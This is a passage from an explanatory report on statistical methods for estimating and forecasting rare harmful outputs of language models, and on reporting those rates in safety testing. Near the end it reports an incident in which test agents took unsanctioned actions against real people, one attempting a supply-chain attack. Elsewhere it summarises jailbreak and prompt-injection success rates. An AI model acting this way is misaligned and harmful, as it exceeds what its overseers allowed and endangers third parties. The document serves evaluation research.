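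The saving is in the number of answers. The saving in computation is probably smaller, because each answer also needs probabilities from both models, at least up to the switch, and choosing the proposal takes further samples. Having fewer answers to judge still helps a good deal when the judge is a large model or a person.

Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors, and one false alarm can badly distort an estimate from a small sample. In the example with equal weights, the tested model gives harmless answers 99.9% of the time and the proposal gives them 80% of the time, so a typical harmless answer has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly labels one of these answers harmful, the error adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to an estimate that should be 0.001. That is as much as 250 correctly labelled failures would add. A person should check the answers labelled harmful that have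 the largest weights.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed commercial model. Angell and colleagues show how to extend it to reasoning text and to conversations, where it would also need a simulated user, but they did not test either extension. Longer texts would make the method harder to use, because the weight of an answer is a product over its tokens, so small differences between the two models accumulate.

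### Reaching rarer failures

Angell and colleagues need some harmful answers to choose a good proposal, and these can be hard to find if failures are extremely rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training a copy of the model towards a related signal that software can measure in every answer. For example, if the failure is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model and grows automatically when the weights become too uneven.

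Tests of the method covered 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output. Such events are far from realistic failures, but they allow an accurate check. At each step of an ordinary sample, the model computes the target token's probability even if it picks another token. Adding up these probabilities until the target appears or the text ends gives an estimate of the event's probability that is right on average. Every sample therefore provides information about tokens that almost never appear.

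For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, 128 samples from the trained copy typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For the more common of these events, the method needed less than 1/800 as much computing as plain sampling, even counting the computing used for training.

For more common failures, training takes more computing than it saves. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, in which three common words had to appear in a given order, the method took about 59 times as much computing as plain sampling to estimate the probability within a factor of ten. For a similar event with a probability of about 1 in 800,000, it took 1/35 as much computing as plain sampling. The reduction in samples needed was also generally smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, so the results may not hold for today's much larger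 models. A tester who picks a poor signal can also still miss the most common way for a model to fail.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, propose a method that samples only from the tested model but takes more samples from partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure. Suppose 1 in 100 answers begins with partial agreement, and 1 in 10 of those turns out harmful. Of 500 answers, about five begin that way. A tester could continue each of the five 20 times and give every continuation a weight of 1/20. About ten of the 100 continuations would be harmful, with a total weight of 0.5, so the estimated failure rate is again 0.5/500 = 0.001. This estimate still depends on only about five independent beginnings, so it is less precise than ten separate failures would suggest.

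*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain, in which each answer is a modified version of the last. The accept-or-reject steps resemble those in Wu and Hilton's MHIS, but each step changes the answer instead of the prompt, by cutting it at a random point and having the model write a new ending. The researchers run chains with different strengths of preference, then combine the results and correct for the preference to recover the original probabilities.

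Their test used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and measured how often it wrote text that was hard to read. The chains used about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples but reached results that were orders of magnitude rarer. Some of the hardest text to read was a name with the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. Doubling the chains' length changed some estimates for the rarest results by almost 100%, but Dorman and colleagues think those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

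The chain needs a score that changes gradually, as reading difficulty does. A verdict of harmful or harmless doesn't show which refusals are closer to failure, so a safety tester would need a graded score that rises as answers approach harm. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their single-token events, it was accurate for moderately common ones but never produced the target when its probability was below about 1 in 100,000.

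### Forecasting the riskiest prompt in a larger deployment

Knowing q exactly for every test prompt isn't enough to determine the risk from untested prompts. A developer may test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions. If a few prompts are much riskier than the rest, the test set probably won't include the worst of them.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a forecasting method for this problem in February 2025. They estimate q for each test prompt and convert it to a score,

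score = -log(-log q),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with q, from -2.63 for a q of 1 in a million to 0.37 for a q of one half. They then take the ten highest scores and, for each, calculate the share of test prompts that score at least as high. If the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line as the score rises, they can extend the line to the score that only 1 in n prompts would reach. They use the corresponding q as a forecast of the highest q among n prompts.

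Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest q is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. Then one prompt in 100 has a q of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a q of at least 1 in 10,000. If the ten points lie on a straight line, the score rises by 0.41 with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Score | Forecast of the highest q |
| --- | --- | --- |
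| 100 | -2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | -2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | -1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | -1.41 | 1.7% |

No test prompt had a q above 0.01%, but the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that would fail about once in 60 answers.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random values approaches one of three types. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight at high values. Jones and colleagues support choosing the Gumbel by analogy to how language models improve steadily with more training. The analogy is loose, so the main evidence for the method is the accuracy of its forecasts.

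In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they might lead a developer to release a model.

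The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but some errors were much larger. If 72% of the errors were at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 3,000. The average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000.

These forecasts used the exact probability of one particular harmful sentence, which differs from q because it leaves out every other wording of the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead used 100 to 500 sampled answers per prompt and a keyword search. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, which is encouraging, but the probabilities in this test were probably higher, which leaves less room for large errors in the ratio.

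The method can also forecast aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one sampled answer:

1 - (1 - q₁) × (1 - q₂) × ... × (1 - qₙ).

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if no prompt is especially risky. If 100,000 prompts are each sampled once, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method.

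All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A small public trial might provide suitable prompts for ordinary use, but attackers change their prompts when they see what works, and users find new purposes for a model after release. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes, and extending the line accounts only for a larger number of similar prompts.

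Angell and colleagues combined their estimates of q with a related forecast. They randomly selected 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used them to predict the highest risk in the other 70%. The predictions were close. However, each request had 25 wordings, so nearly every request had wordings in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests. A stricter test would keep all the wordings of a request in the same group.

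### Forecasting the risk of more draws

A tester may instead want to forecast what will happen if people send each of the same prompts more often. The k-draw formula is enough for a single prompt with a known q. When prompts have different values of q, their combined risk rises quickly at first, as the riskiest prompts fail, and then more slowly.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this with a method called SABER. They assume that q follows a beta distribution across prompts, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When k, the number of draws per prompt, is large, the share of prompts that have not yet failed is then approximately proportional to k^(-α).

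The tester draws n answers to each prompt, counts the failures, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. If R(n) is the share of prompts with at least one failure in n draws, the forecast for a larger number N is

R(N) = 1 - (1 - R(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 40% of prompts have failed after 100 draws and α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 draws is 1 - 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or 70%.

The beta model allows for the likelihood that many prompts with no failures in 100 draws have a small but positive q. If we instead estimated q separately for each prompt and put it into the k-draw formula, those prompts would have an estimated q of zero and a forecast risk of zero for any number of draws. In the example, 60% of the prompts had no failures, so this forecast could never rise above 40%.

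Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using two models, three automated attack methods and two judges. Each attempt used a newly generated attack prompt, so the results measure the success of repeated attacks, not repeated answers to one fixed prompt. From 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the alternative method. In one of the 12 combinations of model, attack method and judge, the actual share was 75.2%, while SABER forecast 74.3% and the alternative forecast 63.4%. SABER's largest error was an underestimate of about six points.

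This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, but in every combination at least 72% of the requests had a success within 1,000 attempts, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for a model that rarely fails. Feng and colleagues note that their simple formula is most accurate when β is small, but β is large when most prompts have a very low q. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 100, which makes the average q about 0.3%. The true risk is 19% after 100 draws and 51% after 1,000, but the simple formula would forecast 59% for 1,000 draws. Their corrected version, which replaces N with N + β + (α - 1)/2 and adjusts n in the same way, gives 51%.

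The beta model also assumes that every prompt has some chance of failure, so its forecast approaches 100% as the number of draws grows. If truncation removed every harmful answer for 20% of the prompts, the true risk could never exceed 80%. The fitted α applies only to the prompts, model, attack method and judge in the test, so changing any of them requires a new fit.

### Why greedy labels cannot supply the estimates

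The methods above that estimate or forecast sampled risk need either randomly sampled answers or actual probabilities, so they can't use a greedy label of 0 or 1. Suppose a tester used greedy decoding as the proposal in importance sampling. The greedy answer would have a proposal probability of 1, so its weight would be P, its path probability at the deployed settings. The estimate would be P if the answer was harmful and 0 if it was harmless. An estimate of P is only the lower bound on q that one greedy run already provides, and an estimate of 0 leaves out every harmful answer that greedy decoding didn't produce.

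The forecasts by Jones and colleagues fail at the first step because values of 0 and 1 have scores of minus and plus infinity, respectively, and no line can fit infinite scores.

In one of their experiments, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as seeking power, and varied the developer's instructions that came before each question. They used only test sets in which the misaligned action never had a probability above one half. Greedy decoding would therefore have chosen the acceptable action every time, and every label would have been 0, whether the misaligned action's probability was 49% or one in a million. From the probabilities, they could still forecast how often a larger set of instructions would push the misaligned action above one half, though their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

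SABER can be run on greedy labels, but its forecast would be misleading. If a tester entered 100 identical greedy runs per request as 100 draws, every request would have either 0 or 100 failures. The best-fitting beta distribution would put all its weight at 0 and 1, with α close to zero, and the forecast would stay at the greedy harm rate however large N became. For Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT, the forecast for 10,000 draws would be 1.6%, compared with a measured rate of 74.0%.

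Greedy decoding does suit rare-event methods that estimate a probability over prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts by a fixed recipe and estimate how often the greedy answers are extremely long or repetitive. Like Parulekar and Liu's method, theirs moves in stages towards more extreme cases, but it varies the prompts instead of the activations. It can produce an estimate from as few as 200 answers. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results depend on the recipe for prompts and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The results also can't show how often the model would give an extremely long answer to one of those prompts if it sampled.

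## How developers and evaluators sample in practice

Testers need repeated random answers to the same prompt to estimate query risk, but most safety benchmarks collect only a few. Broadwater says they usually collect one to three, often at temperature zero, because benchmarks prioritize broad coverage over repetition. Suppose one model always refuses a request and another refuses it nine times in ten. If testers randomly sample three answers, the second model still gets a perfect score 73% of the time. That rises to nearly every time if they collect the three answers at temperature zero, provided the model's temperature-zero answer is a refusal.

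### Averages and worst cases in system cards

Developers publish their own safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both averages and worst cases. To test known jailbreaks, OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts and reported the share of attacks that the model refused, with a 95% confidence interval. The description of this test gives neither the temperature nor the number of answers per prompt, so a reader can't tell whether the result is an average over random answers or the share of prompts with a safe greedy answer. The confidence interval doesn't help, because a tester can calculate one in either case.

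In another test, automated attackers read the model's replies and adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports the worst case over a budget of n attempts, so the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Because the attackers adapt to the replies, the result measures resistance to a persistent opponent, not q for a fixed prompt. If the attempts were independent repeats of one prompt, the failure rate would be the k-draw risk with k = n.

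OpenAI again reports an average for prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. The model resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. That average is consistent with very different success rates for an attacker who repeats each attack 100 times. If a few attacks always work and the rest never do, only 0.21% of attacks will succeed. If every attack has the same 0.21% chance on each attempt, 19% of them will succeed at least once.

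A percentage can be hard to interpret even when the number of attempts is known. In a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt-injection attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, as many as 56% of scenarios could have had at least one success in 200 independent attempts. If it is the share of scenarios with at least one success, the average success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 0.002%.

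The rate of harmful answers also depends on the safeguards around a model. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other protections it uses in production, so the results describe the model alone. If the model's q is 1% and a filter blocks 95% of its harmful answers, users face a q of 0.05%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. A harm rate for Mythos may therefore be too high for Fable, which has extra protections in biology and cybersecurity.

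Comparing a new card with an old one is risky even if both give their sampling settings. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. It also corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results nearly three weeks after publishing the model's card, because it had misconfigured the test.

Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came 69 days after the card for version 5.1. To tell whether an update made a model riskier, a tester should run both versions with the same prompts, settings and judge.

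### Models without a temperature setting

Outside testers can request a greedy answer only if the provider lets them. Tamba reports that Anthropic has deprecated the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so testers can no longer set it to zero. DeepSeek's reasoning model ignores the setting.

Losing control of the temperature matters little to a tester who wants to know what users will see. Other customers of the same service get the same fixed settings, so randomly sampled answers from it estimate the right q. The provider's own chat app may behave differently because it can add hidden instructions or filters.

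A tester who used to collect one greedy answer per prompt will now get one randomly sampled answer, so the results for individual prompts will vary from run to run. This variation comes from sampling and isn't evidence that the model was updated.

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling makes comparisons with older results unreliable. In Miller's example where the probability of a harmless response ranges from 1/3 to 1, the harm rate is 25% under greedy decoding and 33% under sampling. A tester who had only greedy results for an old model and only sampled results for its successor would therefore see the successor as eight percentage points worse, even if the two models were identical. The tester can avoid this by sampling from the old model too, if the provider still offers it.

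Regression tests also need more answers when sampling is random. If a server's greedy decoding is reproducible, a single changed answer shows that an update has affected the model. With random sampling, the tester has to compare rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 2,300 independent answers from each version. Providers could make this easier by offering recorded seeds on a reproducible server, like the one Xin and colleagues built, so testers could replay sampled answers exactly.

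Testers also can't run temperature sweeps when the provider fixes the temperature. The provider could change the setting without renaming the model, so testers should record the date of each test. If the judge model doesn't let them set the temperature either, they can collect several verdicts on each answer and report the average.

### Rates from repeated agent runs

Repeating runs is especially important for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Each step can change the agent's next input, and a live website may respond differently each time, so even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same run twice.

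An incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows why the number of runs matters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in which AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

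If each instance came from a different attempt, the rate is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 23%. At that rate, a tester who ran the agent once would see nothing wrong 84% of the time, and one who ran it five times would still see nothing 43% of the time. A tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance. The interval depends on the attempts being independent and equally risky, which they may not have been, since one challenge could have been much more likely than the other to lead to this conduct.

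In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. If only one of the 122 attempts went that far, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0.02% to 4.5%, which is too wide to show whether such an attack is very rare or would recur every few dozen runs.

In an October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI examined why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. In general, a tester can narrow the range of plausible attack rates by replaying the scenario many times. The tester can also change one detail between replays, such as telling the model that the target is a real person, and compare the attack rates.

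The comparison is stronger evidence when it includes more runs. Suppose the extra information lowers the attack rate from 20% to 10%. A tester would need about 200 runs with the information and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 runs of each, the tester would expect two attacks with the information and four without it, and chance alone often produces a difference that small.

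The starting point also affects what a replay measures. Suppose an agent gets into a tempting situation in 5% of full runs and attacks in 40% of those cases. A replay that starts from the tempting situation will show an attack rate of 40%, while the rate over full runs is 2%. The 40% rate is useful for comparing models or instructions, but only the 2% rate shows how often the attack would happen in normal use.

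### Dividing a budget between prompts and samples

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between testing more prompts and sampling each prompt more often. Suppose they pick N prompts at random from the requests they care about and draw k answers to each. For one prompt, the share of harmful answers has an average of q and a variance of q(1 - q)/k. The value of q also varies from prompt to prompt, which adds Var(q). Averaging over N independent prompts divides both parts by N, so the variance of the estimated harm rate is

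Var(q)/N + E[q(1 - q)]/(Nk),

where E means the average over all prompts.

The total number of calls is Nk. If the budget fixes that number, the second term stays the same however the tester divides the calls, but the first term shrinks as N grows. The most precise estimate of average risk therefore comes from one random answer to each of as many prompts as possible.

Suppose 1% of prompts have a q of 50%, 10% have a q of 1%, and the rest never produce harm. The average q is 0.6%, Var(q) is 0.00247 and E[q(1 - q)] is 0.00349. The table shows four ways to spend 10,000 calls. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on q for a prompt whose answers were all harmless.

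| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error of the harm rate, in points | Prompts in the test with a q of 1% | Number of these expected to show harm | Upper bound for a harmless record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.08 | 1,000 | 10 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.17 | 100 | 9.6 | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 10 | 6.3 | 2.95% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.30% |

With 100 prompts, the standard error is almost as large as the harm rate, mainly because prompts with a q of 50% account for most of the harm and 37% of such tests would include none of them. Drawing more answers to the same 100 prompts wouldn't fix this.

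The fifth column shows that a tester with plenty of prompts can look for rare failures by taking one answer to each. This finds at least as many of the prompts with a q of 1% as any other division of the budget, but it can't show how risky each prompt is. With 10,000 prompts, about 60 would get a harmful answer, around 50 of them with a q of 50% and ten with a q of 1%, and the tester couldn't tell from the results which were which.

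Ten answers per prompt would usually be enough to separate these two groups. A prompt with a q of 50% gives five harmful answers on average, while one with a q of 1% almost always gives none or one. Ranking prompts by rarer failures takes many more answers. To separate a q of 1% from a q of 0.1%, a tester might need 1,000 answers to each prompt, which would include about ten harmful answers at 1% and one at 0.1%.

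The tester also needs more answers per prompt when the list of prompts is fixed. StrongREJECT has 313 requests, so 10,000 calls allow 31 answers to each. If a request has a q of 1 in 1,000, those 31 answers have only a 3% chance of including a harmful one. If all 31 are harmless, the upper bound on q is still 9.2%. Importance sampling can reduce the number of calls needed, but only if the tester has access to the model's weights.

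A tester who cares only about those 313 requests can drop Var(q)/N from the formula, because that term measures uncertainty about prompts outside the test. The remaining error shrinks as the number of answers grows. A tester who wants to apply the result to other requests has to keep Var(q)/N.

A two-stage test can combine some of the advantages of breadth and depth. In the example with three kinds of prompt, the tester could first use 5,000 calls to get one answer to each of 5,000 prompts. The tester could then estimate the average harm rate with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, and would have about 30 flagged prompts. With the remaining 5,000 calls, the tester could collect about 167 more answers to each flagged prompt, enough to tell a q of 50% from a q of 1%.

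The tester should estimate each flagged prompt's q from the new answers only. Every flagged prompt had an answer judged harmful in the first stage, so including that answer would make the estimate too high. The new answers would also help expose prompts the judge flagged by mistake. But the second stage provides no information about the other 4,970 or so prompts, including about 495 with a q of 1%.

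All of this assumes that a new prompt costs nothing, while in practice someone may have to write and check it. If a new prompt costs c times as much as generating and judging one answer, the number of answers per prompt that gives the most precise average is

k = √(c × E[q(1 - q)]/Var(q)).

In the example, if a new prompt costs as much as 100 answers, k is about 12. It can make sense to repeat each scenario even more in agent tests, because a realistic challenge may take weeks to build. AISI ran 122 attempts at two challenges, an average of 61 each.

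The formula also assumes that answers are sampled at random and prompts are independent, so it doesn't apply to temperature-zero answers or to rewordings of a prompt that tend to fail together.

### What a test report needs to state

To judge a harm rate, readers need to know how the tester produced it. The table gives these details for a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts with ten answers each.

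| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model and safeguards | Exact version and test date; production filters switched off |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95, no top-k limit, at most 1,000 tokens |
| Prompts and samples | 1,000 prompts drawn at random from user requests; 10 independent answers to each |
| Judge | Model version, instructions, temperature and threshold for harm; share of repeated verdicts that differed |
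| Result | 60 harmful answers in 10,000, or 0.6% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 0.27% to 0.93% for the average; upper bound of 26% for each prompt with ten harmless answers |
| Expected use | One million similar requests, with about 2,700 to 9,300 harmful answers if users get the model without filters |

Reporting "default settings" is not enough, because defaults differ between providers and can change. If the tester can't see or control a setting, the report should name the service and say that its settings were unknown. Tamba recommends publishing safety scores together with the rate at which graders disagree.

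The interval in the table uses the standard error of 0.17 points from the budget example, which accounts for correlation among the ten answers to each prompt. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.08 points and make the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

A similar mistake is possible when a test finds no harm at all. If ten answers to each of 1,000 independent prompts are all harmless, applying the 3/n rule to the 10,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.03%. That bound is correct if every prompt has the same q. But if some prompts always fail and the others never do, ten answers to one prompt provide no more information than one, and the bound is 0.30%. The higher figure is safe in both cases because it needs only one random answer from each prompt.

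A description of expected use should also include how often people will send the same prompt. In the budget example, with ten answers per prompt, about 2% of the prompts would produce at least one harmful answer. If 100 people each sent every prompt once, that share would rise to about 7%. The average harm rate would be 0.6% in both cases, so a report that gave only the average would not show the difference.

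Test prompts may also be much harder than ordinary requests. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is probably closer to everyday use, at least for coding within the company. If a kind of misconduct never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 18,000.

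To convert a result on hard prompts into expected harm, a developer needs to know how common such prompts are. Suppose a model fails on 10% of them, and they make up 1 in 10,000 requests. A million requests would then include about 100 hard prompts and produce about ten failures on them, plus any failures on the other 999,900 requests, which the benchmark didn't test.
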